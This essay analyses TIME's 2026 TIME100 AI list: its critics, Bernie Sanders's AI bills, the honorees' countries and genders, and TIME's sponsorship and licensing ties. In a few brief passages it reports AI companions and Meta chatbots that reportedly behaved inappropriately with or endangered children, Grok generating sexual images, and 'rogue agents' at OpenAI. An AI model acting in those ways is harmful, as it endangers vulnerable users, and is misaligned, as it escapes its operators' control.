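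Shuler founded the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute in 2021, according to a statement that The School Leader (2026) reposted. The statement also credits unions under her leadership with winning protections against some uses of AI in their contracts. The federation later launched a task force on state and local AI laws, then its Workers First Initiative on AI, which it describes as a set of principles for developing and using AI at work and a national program to educate and mobilize members.

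The contracts are probably the best evidence of Shuler's influence, because a contract binds an employer whether or not a legislature acts. But most American workers don't belong to a union, so such contracts protect only a minority of the people whose jobs AI might change.

### Gordon-Levitt and Sulzberger

The Express Tribune says Gordon-Levitt, of the Creators Coalition on AI, has argued for protecting creators and for giving artists and the public more say in how companies develop and use AI.

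His campaigning goes well beyond the film industry. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Joseph Gordon-Levitt* calls him the UN's first global advocate for "human-centric digital governance". In September 2025 he spoke out about Meta's chatbots endangering children, and in January 2026 he supported a Utah bill on AI and child safety. The next month he called for the repeal of Section 230, the American law that protects internet platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

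Fortune (2025) reported Gordon-Levitt's argument that companies can't be left to supervise themselves. He pointed to AI companions that reportedly behaved inappropriately with children, and said the companies' own ethicists had approved such features. Meta spokesman Andy Stone responded to similar criticism by noting that Gordon-Levitt's wife had been on the board of OpenAI, a Meta rival. That connection is fair to mention, but it doesn't answer his point about children.

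A.G. Sulzberger, publisher of The New York Times, is also a critic, though he is counted among the company executives. In December 2023 his company sued OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of using millions of its articles to train AI models without permission. It has since licensed articles to Amazon for AI use, so it doesn't object to AI companies using its journalism if they pay.

A ruling for the newspaper could force AI companies to pay for much of their training data, so Sulzberger arguably has more direct leverage over OpenAI than Shuler or Gordon-Levitt does. Counting him as a civil society figure would make the 2026 minimum five.

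### Are critics with institutions behind them new?

In his 2026 letter, according to The State of AI, Jacobs describes a growing coalition of politicians and advocates warning about where AI is heading, and names Sanders, Shuler and Gordon-Levitt. The commentary goes further, claiming that such critics are new and contrasting the worried researchers of 2023 with "a senator, a union federation and a newspaper".

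Of those three, only the newspaper has no clear precedent. Murphy, a senator, was on the 2025 list, and Mathenge represented a union on the 2023 list. Mathenge had led a team in Kenya that read disturbing text so that OpenAI could train its models to avoid it. Jacobs drew attention to such work in the 2023 letter, which described the "often obscured human labor" that makes language models safe.

Many of the other 2023 critics also led or worked for organizations. Whittaker ran one with a widely used product, and Buolamwini, Harris and Revanur had each founded a campaign group. Chander worked for a network that was lobbying the European Union over the AI Act. Vestager, though not an opponent of AI, had the European Commission's backing when she took on technology companies.

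Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group that criticizes the power of large technology companies, was one of 18 people on the 2024 cover. Khan ran a federal agency that could demand documents and sue companies, which gave her more legal power than Sanders has as one of 100 senators. The Pope, who was on the 2025 list, leads a church with more than a billion members.

Two earlier honorees, Alondra Nelson and McKernan, fit the commentary's description better. TIME listed Nelson in 2023 as a researcher and policy adviser. She had helped lead the White House science office, which published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in 2022, but had left the government before the list came out. McKernan, an artist, was one of several plaintiffs in a lawsuit and had lawyers but no organization. Gordon-Levitt's coalition does some of what McKernan was trying to do in court, but for creative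 workers as a group.

The claim is therefore wrong as stated, but the two organizations differ greatly in size. More than 150 workers met in Nairobi to set up Mathenge's union in May 2023, and the AFL-CIO is about 100,000 times that size. Mathenge's members did the work that made AI products usable, while most of Shuler's members work in other industries and worry about what employers will do with those products. A federation like hers can make AI an election issue, which a small group of content moderators in Kenya could not.

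It is harder to tell whether the coalition Jacobs describes has grown on the list, though he may well be right about American politics. TIME named eight campaigners and representatives in 2023, and the only ones known so far in 2026 are Shuler and Gordon-Levitt.

### How far the critics agree

Sanders, Shuler and Gordon-Levitt all want governments to impose rules on AI companies rather than let the companies write their own, but they otherwise want different things. Shuler told TIME, "We are not anti-technology," and said that unions oppose AI only when it is unregulated. Gordon-Levitt has said he believes AI can do a lot of good. Sanders wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

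They also disagree about who should own the companies. In June 2026 Sanders proposed that the government take a stake in AI companies and use it to pay people $1,000 a year (Munis, 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, Fortune). When the news site Semafor asked Shuler about similar proposals, in which leading AI companies would give equity to the Trump administration and share the returns with Americans, she was skeptical, saying this had not been the unions' vision of how the economy could work better.

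If the public received a yearly payment from AI companies, people would have a reason to want those companies to grow, even by replacing workers. Unions would rather protect jobs and wages directly.

### Sanders before and after the list

Sanders had made a more drastic proposal in March 2026, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would immediately halt the building of AI data centers across the United States. According to his Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the aim was to slow AI down and "give democracy a chance to catch up". Ocasio-Cortez's reasons included government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills.

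Towns and counties in states including Missouri, Indiana, Georgia and North Carolina had been passing temporary bans on data centers since August 2025, according to a news report on Bernie Sanders's Senate website. In December, more than 200 advocacy groups, led by the environmental organization Food and Water Watch, asked Congress for a national moratorium because of electricity bills and climate change. Sanders was the first member of Congress to back the groups, and other progressives followed. By the time of the bill, at least 11 states were considering similar policies.

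He has influenced the debate, seemingly by connecting a local complaint about electricity to a national argument about AI. But his influence is easy to overstate, since the local bans came first and many people who object to a nearby data center may have no opinion about superintelligence.

On 3 September 2026, a week after TIME published the list, Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and repeated his call to pause advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

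Sanders introduced the bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, that month with Representative Greg Casar. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. As the headline suggests, the magazine considers the list of precursors broad enough to cover systems that people already use. This is a serious problem for the bill, because a ban on something nobody has built has to describe it by its early signs, which capable but ordinary systems may also show.

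The bill has not become law. In November Casar said that a priority in the next Congress would be a narrower measure banning recursive self-improvement, which Jack Clark has warned about. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again asked for both the pause and the ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

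## Countries represented, and the share of women

Of the 72 people known so far from the 2026 list, 50 work for organizations based in the United States and nine for organizations in mainland China. The 72nd name, researcher and writer Andy Masley, comes from *Time назвал 100 самых влиятельных людей в сфере ИИ* (Вильтовский, 2026), an article on the Russian site Lifehacker.

| Where the organization is based | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (60 names) | 2026 (72 names) |
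|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 67 | 64 | at least 41 | at least 50 |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 9 | at least 1 | at least 2 |
| Canada | 4 | 3 | at least 1 | at least 1 |
| Rest of Europe | 4 | 4 | at least 3 | at least 4 |
| Mainland China | 3 | 5 | at least 4 | 9 |
| India | 4 | 3 | at least 1 | at least 2 |
| Africa | 4 | 2 | at least 3 | at least 1 |
| Gulf states | 1 | 3 | at least 1 | none known |
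| Elsewhere, or United Nations | 2 | 7 | at least 5 | at least 3 |

The table assigns each person to the country where the organization TIME prints under their name has its headquarters, regardless of nationality. Google DeepMind counts as British because its headquarters are in London. Artists and others without an organization are counted in the country where they live. A few cases could go either way. For example, the voice-software company ElevenLabs has main offices in both New York and London, and counts here as American. Deciding such cases differently would change the American total by two or three people.

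The American share seems to be falling slowly. Among the Leaders and Innovators, whose names are complete for every edition except 2025, it was 71% in 2023 (34 of 48), 68% in 2024 (27 of 40) and 63% in 2026 (32 of 51). A little over 60% of the Shapers and Thinkers were based in the United States in both 2023 and 2024. If that is also true in 2026, the full 2026 list has about 62 Americans by this definition, compared with 67 in 2023.

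### Nine people from Chinese organizations

| Honoree | Organization | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Rubo | ByteDance | Social media and AI models |
| Eddie Wu | Alibaba | Online shopping, cloud computing and AI models |
| He Tingbo | Huawei | Telecommunications equipment and chips |
| Liang Mong Song | SMIC | Chip manufacturing |
| Stella Li | BYD | Electric cars |
| Yang Zhilin | Moonshot AI | AI models |
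| Zhang Peng | Zhipu | AI models |
| Deng Taihua | AgiBot | Humanoid robots |
| Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Research and safety testing |

All but Zhou are company executives. In 2024, only two of the five people from mainland China ran companies: Liang Rubo, and Wang Xiaochuan of the model developer Baichuan. The other three were a regulator, Zhuang Rongwen, and two professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Linghan. The three people from mainland China in 2023 were Robin Li of the search company Baidu, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

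The 2026 executives come from very different businesses. 凤凰网, summarizing TIME's profiles, reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 345 million monthly users in March. BYD trained its driver-assistance system on data from 3.15 million cars and now processes more than 200 million kilometers of driving a day. AgiBot sold 5,100 robots last year, and Deng told TIME he wants the robots to do useful work in factories, warehouses, shops and hotels.

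The two chip executives are on the list largely because China can't freely buy the most advanced foreign chips. Liang Mong Song worked at TSMC and Samsung before joining SMIC in 2017, and has since narrowed the company's technical gap with the leading manufacturers. Chip makers usually improve their products by making transistors smaller, which requires equipment that He Tingbo's company, Huawei, has trouble getting. In May, Huawei proposed to concentrate instead on shortening the time signals take to travel through a chip, partly by folding its circuits into a more compact arrangement. It expects this to give its best chips the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031, though this forecast is better evidence of Huawei's ambition than of its present influence.

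Xiao Hong, the Chinese founder of Manus, is the hardest person to place by country. Manus makes AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer for the user. It began in China but moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and the American company Meta bought it at the end of that year for $2 billion to $3 billion. In July 2026, the Chinese company Tencent and other former investors were reportedly discussing buying it back at a similar price. The table lists Xiao under "Elsewhere"; counting Manus as Chinese would raise China's total to ten.

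### Why the counts of Chinese honorees differ

凤凰网 reported 11 people of Chinese origin on the 2026 list, down from 13 in 2025. *《时代》杂志公布 2026 年全球 AI 百大人物榜* (杨, 2026), an article for the technology news site DoNews, named nine people from China's domestic AI industry, although the page's summary says eight. The State of AI also named nine people, but not the same nine.

All three include the eight company executives in the table above. They differ on three other people:

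| Source | Total | Zhou Bowen | Xiao Hong | Fei-Fei Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 凤凰网 | 11 | yes | yes | yes |
| 杨 | 9 | yes | no | no |
| The State of AI | 9 | no | yes | no |

凤凰网 went by ethnic origin, so it included Li, who has spent her whole career in the United States. 杨 went by employer and left out both Li and Manus.

The count of 11 appears too low by its own definition. It leaves out Mark Chen of OpenAI and Alfred Lin of Sequoia, who both come from Taiwanese families, and perhaps Hon Weng Chong, who runs the Australian company Cortical Labs. Their links to Taiwan or Southeast Asia don't explain the omission, because 凤凰网 included Liang Mong Song, who is from Taiwan, and listed Jensen Huang and C.C. Wei among those who had dropped off since 2025. Adding Chen, Lin and Chong would bring the total to 14, one more than in 2025, though the 2025 figure may also omit people.

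So the reported fall from 13 to 11 is a poor measure of China's place on the list. Counted by employer, mainland China had two Leaders and Innovators in 2023, three in 2024, at least four in 2025 and eight in 2026. Its 2025 total across all categories is less certain, but it is at most ten, because at least three of the 13 people 凤凰网 counted (Huang, Wei and presumably Li) worked outside mainland China.

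### New names in the same industries

Nine of the 11 people 凤凰网 counts were on the list for the first time. Liang Rubo was on the 2024 list, and Li had also appeared before. Besides Huang and Wei, 凤凰网 mentions that Liang Wenfeng of the model developer DeepSeek, Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree dropped off. James Peng of the self-driving company Pony.ai did too. None of the four people known to be from mainland China on the 2025 list is on the 2026 list.

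This is high turnover even for the TIME100 AI, but the industries represented changed much less than the people. Huawei is still represented, by He Tingbo. AgiBot's Deng is the new robot maker, and Yang and Zhang run model developers that compete with DeepSeek. TIME may have wanted new people from the same few fields. DeepSeek also seemed more important in 2025, after one of its models panicked American technology investors that January.

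Вильтовский argues that the absence of Wang, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and Masayoshi Son shows TIME's emphasis moving from suppliers of computing power to people who build applications and "ecosystems". Of the four, only Huang is clearly such a supplier. Wang's company, Unitree, sells robots, and Zuckerberg's builds data centers mainly for its own use. Hardware suppliers also have more places among the Leaders and Innovators in 2026 than in any earlier edition.

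### How Chinese media read the list

Both Chinese articles emphasized the magazine's cover. 杨's headline named Eddie Wu alongside Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and 凤凰网's headline began with Wu and Li, the only two people of Chinese origin on the cover. 凤凰网 saw their presence as a sign that major international media were paying more attention to Chinese AI.

Its conclusion was otherwise fairly restrained. It said the United States still led in research on general-purpose models and the basic technology around them, and noted how many places OpenAI and Anthropic had. It found the range of Chinese companies encouraging, from internet platforms and model developers to chip and robot makers. It took this to mean that AI competition now extends well beyond language models. The names support this. TIME chose one person from each of nine Chinese organizations, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have at least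 three people each.

Sam Jacobs wrote that Moonshot's models sometimes beat the most advanced American ones, which gave Chinese readers another reason to be pleased. TIME's profile of Yang is more cautious, reporting Moonshot's claim that its latest model, Kimi K3, can rival leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on certain benchmarks, or standard tests. An earlier version, K2, had a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and K3 has nearly three times as many. The profile also mentions rumors that Moonshot will go public at a valuation of $50 billion. Вильтовский puts its current value at $30 billion.

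Zhipu has had similar results. According to 凤凰网, its GLM-5.3 model scored 88.2 in August on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of how well models work through a computer's command line. This was three points higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which the article says most people consider the stronger model. That fits Jacobs's "sometimes", since a model can win on one test and still be behind on most others.

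The State of AI goes further and says "the frontier is no longer being described as American". The list doesn't really support this. Ten of the 17 known laboratory executives work for companies based in the United States, and only two, Yang and Zhang, work for Chinese ones. Adding Wu of Alibaba and Liang Rubo of ByteDance, whose companies also develop leading models, would bring the Chinese total to four. The list shows only that TIME now treats Chinese developers as serious competitors.

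### India

Two of the known 2026 honorees work in India: Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam AI, which develops models for Indian languages, and Utkarsh Saxena of the courtroom nonprofit Adalat AI. There were four in 2023: Manu Chopra of Karya, Kalika Bali, and the brothers Romesh and Sunil Wadhwani. The three in 2024 were the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, the actor Anil Kapoor, and Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the technology company Infosys. Mitesh Khapra of IIT Madras is the only one known from 2025.

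India's total, like China's, is very different when people are counted by origin rather than employer. Kumar (2026), in *Caltech’s Anima Anandkumar figures in TIME 100 AI list*, an article for the Indian American news site The American Bazaar, presents Anandkumar as an Indian American honoree. At least four other people on the 2026 list grew up in India and now run American organizations: Arvind Krishna of IBM, Sanjay Mehrotra of Micron, Arvind Raman of NIST and Suchi Saria of Bayesian Health. Including all five would raise India's total from two to at least seven, not far below China's nine by employer.

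Both ways of counting are reasonable, but they measure different things. Raghavan's place on the list is evidence that India has AI companies that matter outside India. Krishna's place is very little evidence of that, but it does reflect something about Indian education and emigration.

### Africa

The only 2026 honoree known to be from Africa is Moustapha Cissé, whose company, Kera Health Platforms, is based in Senegal. The 2023 list had four: Pelonomi Moiloa of Lelapa AI in South Africa, Kate Kallot of Amini in Kenya, the Senegalese artist Linda Dounia Rebeiz and the union organizer Richard Mathenge.

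Both of the Africans on the 2024 list, like Mathenge, represented content moderators. Mophat Okinyi chaired their union in Kenya and Kauna Malgwi its Nigerian chapter. (TIME also listed the presidents of two American unions that year, Becky Pringle of the National Education Association and Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild of America West. With these four, the 2024 list had at least six labor and civil society figures, not two. It also had two American legislators, Senator Martin Heinrich and the California state senator Scott Wiener.)

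By 2025 the emphasis had moved to business and research. Strive Masiyiwa's Cassava Technologies was building data centers, Mfikeyi Makayi ran the African operations of KoBold Metals, which uses AI to look for mineral deposits, and Benjamin Rosman was a professor in South Africa. Cissé continues this pattern. The known names no longer include people who did low-paid work for the industry, but such people would probably be among the Shapers, and most of the Shapers' names are missing.

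### Europe, Ukraine and the Gulf

Britain had 11 people on the 2023 list and nine on the 2024 list, more than any other country except the United States. Five of the 11 worked at Google DeepMind. Britain's two known members of the 2026 list are Lila Ibrahim, also of DeepMind, and Josh Payne of the data center company Nscale. Among the Leaders and Innovators, Britain's number fell from four in both 2023 and 2024 to two in 2026, so some of the decline is probably real.

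TIME has chosen more AI developers from the rest of Europe since the first list. In 2023 it chose Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission and the campaigner Sarah Chander, who both wanted to regulate AI, but nobody who ran an AI company on the continent. The 2024 list had Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral, Christophe Fouquet of the Dutch company ASML, and another European commissioner, Thierry Breton. The 2026 list has at least two founders of AI laboratories, Uljan Sharka of Domyn in Italy and Yann LeCun, whose new company has its headquarters in Paris. It also includes Peter Steinberger, the Austrian developer who created OpenClaw.

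Ukraine's first known honoree is Valerii Borovyk, founder of First Contact, which makes military drones. TIME put him among the Leaders with the heads of far larger companies. The war lets Ukrainian companies test AI in combat, which probably matters more to TIME than First Contact's size.

The Gulf states had one honoree in 2023, Omar Al Olama, the Emirati AI minister. They had three in 2024: Faisal Al Bannai and Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed of the United Arab Emirates, and Yasir Al-Rumayyan, who runs Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Tareq Amin of Humain, a Saudi AI company, was an Innovator in 2025. No one from the Gulf is among the known 2026 honorees, but any there are may be among the missing Shapers, the category where TIME put Al Olama, Tahnoun and Al-Rumayyan.

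### How many women are on each list

The Daily Tribune reported that the first list had 41 women and nonbinary people, and a count of the names gives the same figure. No later list is known to have had nearly as many.

| Edition | Names covered | Women and nonbinary people | Among the Leaders | Among the Innovators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 41 | 6 of 25 | 11 of 23 |
| 2024 | 100 | 30 | 2 of 15 | 6 of 25 |
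| 2025 | 60 | at least 17 | 2 of 24 | at least 6 of 24 |
| 2026 | 72 | at least 18 | 5 of 26 | 6 of 25 |

The 2026 list would match the 2023 total only if women or nonbinary people held 23 of the 28 missing places, which is very unlikely. They made up 46% of the Shapers and Thinkers in 2023 and 37% in 2024, and similar rates in 2026 would give a total of 29 to 34. The 2026 total is therefore probably close to the 2024 one.

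The number of women fell most between the 2023 and 2024 lists, when TIME chose fewer artists and academic critics of AI. Six of the nine artists on the 2023 list were women, as were five of the seven researchers best known for criticizing AI products and companies. None of these 11 women was on the 2024 list, which had 11 fewer women in total. Other women also joined and left the list, so the match is partly a coincidence, but it suggests that choosing fewer artists and critics contributed to the fall.

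The interest in hardware hasn't raised the share of women. He Tingbo is the only woman among the nine people known to supply chips or computing capacity in 2026. Joint entries raised the share a little, since they include three of the 11 women among the Leaders and Innovators.

### Too many North Americans and too many men?

Of the 72 known names on the 2026 list, most work for organizations in the United States or Canada (51), and most are men (54). A complaint shared on Bluesky was that the list has too many North Americans and too many men.

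The complaint about North Americans is weaker. Their share of the Leaders and Innovators fell from 75% in 2023 to 65% in 2026, and much of the world's most advanced AI does come from American companies. Ignoring that would make a list of influential people less accurate. It is still fair to ask why none of the people known to be on the 2026 list works in Latin America, since TIME included the Chilean environmental activist Tania Rodríguez in 2024 and Ana Helena Ulbrich of Brazil in 2025.

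This complaint also conflicts with the more common one about missing executives. Other critics wanted TIME to include Huang, Zuckerberg, Lisa Su and Demis Hassabis, but three of those four are from American companies and three are men.

The complaint about men is harder to dismiss. Since 2023, the number of women among the Innovators has fallen from 11 of 23 to six of 25, though hundreds of founders, artists and scientists could plausibly fill those places. The number has hardly changed among the Leaders, where TIME has much less choice because they mostly run the largest AI companies, and most of those companies have male chief executives.

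## TIME's sponsors, its ties to AI companies and the honorees' publicity

In an essay published the week the 2026 list came out, The State of AI argued that the list also supports a business, in which TIME sells sponsorships and brings the industry together at events. This criticism differs from the complaints about missing executives and too few women, which assume that TIME is simply trying to pick the right 100 people. The writer doesn't accuse TIME of anything improper and praises much of the reporting, but thinks readers should keep the business in mind.

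TIME is open about having such a business. In a December 2025 press release, it described its live events as "built on the powerful TIME100 and Person of the Year franchises".

### Sponsors and events

According to The State of AI, the consulting firm Deloitte is the premier sponsor of the 2026 list. The travel site Booking.com and the technology services company Cognizant are "signature partners". TIME scheduled a dinner in San Francisco for 14 September, and the announced speakers included the chief executives of Deloitte Consulting, Cognizant and Booking.com's parent company. Two honorees, Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, were also due to speak.

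The State of AI is the only source for the sponsors, the dinner and TIME's plan to start a TIME100 AI Leadership Forum in Washington in 2027. The essay is wrong about some of the earlier lists, so these details may also be wrong.

Still, its account of the sponsors is plausible. TIME announced that Deloitte and Booking.com were also signature partners of its 2026 Women of the Year Leadership Forum. Executives from Deloitte, Booking.com's parent company and Target, another sponsor, were among the speakers. The Washington forum may well follow the same model. Deloitte and Booking.com's support for an event that has little to do with AI suggests they are paying for a place at TIME's events generally, not for influence over this list.

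TIME has held sponsored AI events since the first TIME100 AI list. TIME's *Celebrating top women working on artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a dinner for more than 60 guests in San Francisco, five weeks after that list appeared. Meta presented the dinner, and one of its vice presidents attended, along with two honorees, Fei-Fei Li and Sneha Revanur. Six days later, TIME and Meta held a breakfast in New York about how marketing executives can use AI, where TIME's editor in chief, Sam Jacobs, conducted an interview.

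At least one person, Dan Macsai, works on both the list and TIME's events business. TIME credits him as one of eight editors of the 2026 list besides Ayesha Javed, who led the selection. He is also TIME's chief strategy officer and expanded its events business from three events to 31, according to *Dan Macsai, Chief Strategy Officer at TIME Magazine, joins Skift Meetings Forum* (2026), a conference mailing reposted on a blog. Macsai may only have edited profiles and had no say over who was chosen. But many news organizations try to keep editorial decisions separate from sponsorship, and his two roles make that separation less clear at TIME.

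### Which of these companies have had honorees

| Company | Tie to TIME | Known honorees |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Premier sponsor of the 2026 list | none |
| Booking.com | Partner of the 2026 list | none |
| Cognizant | Partner of the 2026 list | Ravi Kumar S (2025, 2026) |
| Salesforce | Its chief executive bought TIME in 2018 | Clara Shih (2023), Adam Evans (2025) |
| Meta | Presented a TIME dinner in 2023 | Yann LeCun (2023), Mark Zuckerberg (2024, 2025), Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman (2025) |
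| Intel | Paid for an interview with an executive | Sandra Rivera (2023) |
| OpenAI | Licenses TIME's articles | at least one in every edition |

There is no evidence that sponsorship affects who gets on the list, and The State of AI also reports seeing none. Neither Deloitte nor Booking.com has anyone among the 72 known 2026 honorees, though Deloitte would be the most obvious buyer if companies could buy places. Meta's dinner doesn't seem to have won it lasting favor, since TIME left Zuckerberg out in 2026 and chose nobody from Meta as a Leader or Innovator.

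Cognizant is the most awkward case. Kumar, its chief executive, is one of only five people known to be on both the 2025 and 2026 lists. The other four, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Li, are all much better known for their work on AI. TIME kept Kumar on the 2026 list but dropped Jensen Huang. It also published a separate feature, *Why Cognizant CEO Ravi Kumar S Wants to Tax AI Use* (2026), five days before the dinner.

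There are reasonable explanations for choosing Kumar. TIME's profile of him, by Aimee Groth, is mostly about his views on tax. He argues that the tax system favors investing in capital over employing people, and that higher taxes on capital instead of payroll would preserve jobs until AI creates new ones. Cognizant employs roughly 356,000 people, many of them in a business that AI could transform, so his decisions about automation matter. TIME also chose the head of a similar company, Nigel Vaz of Publicis Sapient, as a Leader in 2026.

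TIME first named Kumar in 2025. If Cognizant became a partner only in 2026, his place on the list may have encouraged the company to sponsor it. Something similar seems to have happened with Intel. TIME listed Rivera in 2023 as head of Intel's data center and AI group. She later appeared as chief executive of Altera, an Intel company, in TIME's *Executive Spotlight*, a series of interviews labelled as paid for by companies. Booking.com and Meta have also paid for interviews in the series.

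If companies spend more with TIME after it honors their executives, TIME has a commercial reason to choose people whose employers have large marketing budgets, even if nobody offers to pay for a place. Outsiders would find such a bias very hard to detect, because large companies also tend to have the most influence.

TIME could at least make the connection easier to see. Groth's profile doesn't mention that Cognizant is a partner, although the interviews in *Executive Spotlight* are clearly labelled. TIME presumably announced its sponsors publicly, since The State of AI gives their exact titles, but someone who reads only Kumar's profile would not learn about the partnership.

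### The owner and the licensing agreement

Marc Benioff, who runs the business software company Salesforce, bought TIME with his wife, Lynne, in 2018. Salesforce sells AI products, so Benioff has a direct financial interest in the industry.

The list shows little sign of favoritism toward Benioff's company, Salesforce. TIME named Shih, then chief executive of Salesforce AI, as a Leader in 2023 and named Evans, who managed the same division, in 2025. Benioff was not a Leader in either year. Microsoft had two Leaders in 2023, so one from Salesforce was hardly excessive. Nobody from Salesforce is among the known 2026 honorees.

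Jacobs and Javed, the two editors most closely associated with the list, have some contact with the owner's company. Salesforce names both as speakers at one of its events, along with Ethan Mollick, a 2024 honoree. This shows only that the editors took part in the event.

TIME also has a commercial agreement with OpenAI, a multi-year deal announced in June 2024 that lets OpenAI use TIME's current articles and archive in its products. Altman's place on every list is weak evidence of a conflict, because TIME first chose him nine months before the agreement and any serious list would include him. In 2026 TIME named A.G. Sulzberger, whose newspaper is suing OpenAI, as a Leader, which suggests that the agreement has not made the editors too cautious.

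### Asking established people for names

The State of AI's other main objection is that nominations from prominent people partly measure whom the field wants recognized. This objection applies even if everyone is honest. An executive who is asked for names will probably think first of people they have met, admire or do business with. They may not know about important work in another country or an unfashionable part of the field. They also have little reason to suggest people who want to restrict their business. If several executives know the same people, TIME may hear the same name many times and take it as independent agreement.

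But asking insiders also helps TIME find people few readers could have named, such as the co-chief executive of a Chinese chip maker or the head of a small organization that tests AI models. Editors who relied on news coverage instead would probably choose even more people who were already famous. TIME should ask a wide range of insiders, including critics and people outside the United States, and check what they say. It may well do this, but it doesn't publish enough about its sources for anyone to judge.

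The lack of detail matters more because of the sponsors. Publicis Sapient's announcement about Vaz (2026) describes the people TIME consulted only as "expert sources and industry leaders". The executives who speak at TIME's dinners are industry leaders too, and TIME has published nothing that rules out asking them for recommendations. TIME could settle this by naming the people it consults, or by promising not to take suggestions from sponsors.

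### The reporting in the profiles

The main reply to these criticisms is that TIME does original reporting for the list. The essay *The State of AI* readily accepts this and singles out Zuckerberg's phone call to LeCun, the figures on Harvey's clients, and the OpenAI feature. TIME published the feature, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* by Alex Heath, the day before the list. Heath's account of departing executives and rogue agents is not one a company would write about itself.

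Musk would not have chosen to include Grok's sexual images in his profile either. A company that wants friendlier treatment can get it from *Executive Spotlight*, which TIME describes as a way for executives to show off "their brand's innovations in a thought-leadership setting". The difference between *Executive Spotlight* and the profiles is good evidence that the profiles are not just advertising.

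But some profiles are less probing than others. Groth quotes only Kumar on his tax proposal, and doesn't ask an economist whether taxing capital would protect jobs or just discourage investment. The State of AI calls TIME's work "access reporting", which depends on important people agreeing to talk. They are more likely to agree when the result is a place on a list of influential people.

Good reporting also doesn't show that TIME chose the right people, since a reporter can write an excellent profile of someone who doesn't belong in the top 100. It is stronger evidence against the view that the list exists only to sell sponsorships, because TIME could attract guests to a dinner with much less work.

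The business may help pay for more journalism. The State of AI reports that Jacobs used his 2026 letter to announce new AI reporters in London, Washington and San Francisco. He also plans to relaunch the AI newsletter *In the Loop*, which came out twice a week in August, and eventually publish it five days a week. In promotional material, TIME (2026) describes the newsletter's readers as concentrated in communications, corporate affairs, advisory work and technology. Some of them presumably write the announcements companies make when their executives appear on the list.

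### How employers used the list

By lunchtime on the day TIME published the 2026 list, the Chinese robot maker AgiBot had issued a full press release about its founder, Deng Taihua, and the American picture agency Shutterstock had issued one about Alessandra Sala, according to The State of AI. Both releases included quotes from executives and photo credits, so the writer concluded that the companies had prepared them in advance.

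Cognizant's *Ravi Kumar S Recognized on TIME100 AI List for Shaping the Future* (2026) appeared at 8:43 a.m. in New York, 41 minutes after TIME's list went online and 13 minutes after TIME (2026) issued its own press release. TIME must have told at least some honorees or their employers beforehand, which is normal for an award.

In the announcement, Cognizant presents the honor as recognition of Kumar's work on AI for businesses and of the company's "emergence as one of the leading AI builders". The announcement doesn't mention his tax proposal, which is the main subject of TIME's profile, or Cognizant's partnership with TIME. Stephen Rohleder, the chair of Cognizant's board, calls Kumar one of the few chief executives "actively shaping the AI revolution". Rohleder also praised him when Cognizant (2025) announced his first appearance on the list.

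Publicis Sapient used its announcement of Vaz's selection to advertise three of its products, claiming that one had helped a drug company cut the cost of producing content by up to 45%. The company's description of how TIME chose the list is very similar to Climate Change AI's from 2025, so TIME probably gives honorees standard wording.

Nonprofits and universities also use the list for their own publicity. Climate Change AI quoted its co-founder, Priya Donti, arguing that the development of AI should follow "actual climate needs and planetary limits". Princeton University counted six honorees in 2023, including Richard Socher, who had been a graduate student there for one academic year.

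These announcements are therefore poor evidence of why TIME chose someone or how much influence the person has. They do show why a place on the list is valuable to an employer. TIME benefits too, because the companies direct their customers and investors to its website. Publicis Sapient also included the date the magazine would go on sale.

On 22 September, less than four weeks after the AI list, TIME published its first list of Executives of the Year in technology and data, which gave another group of companies an honor to announce.
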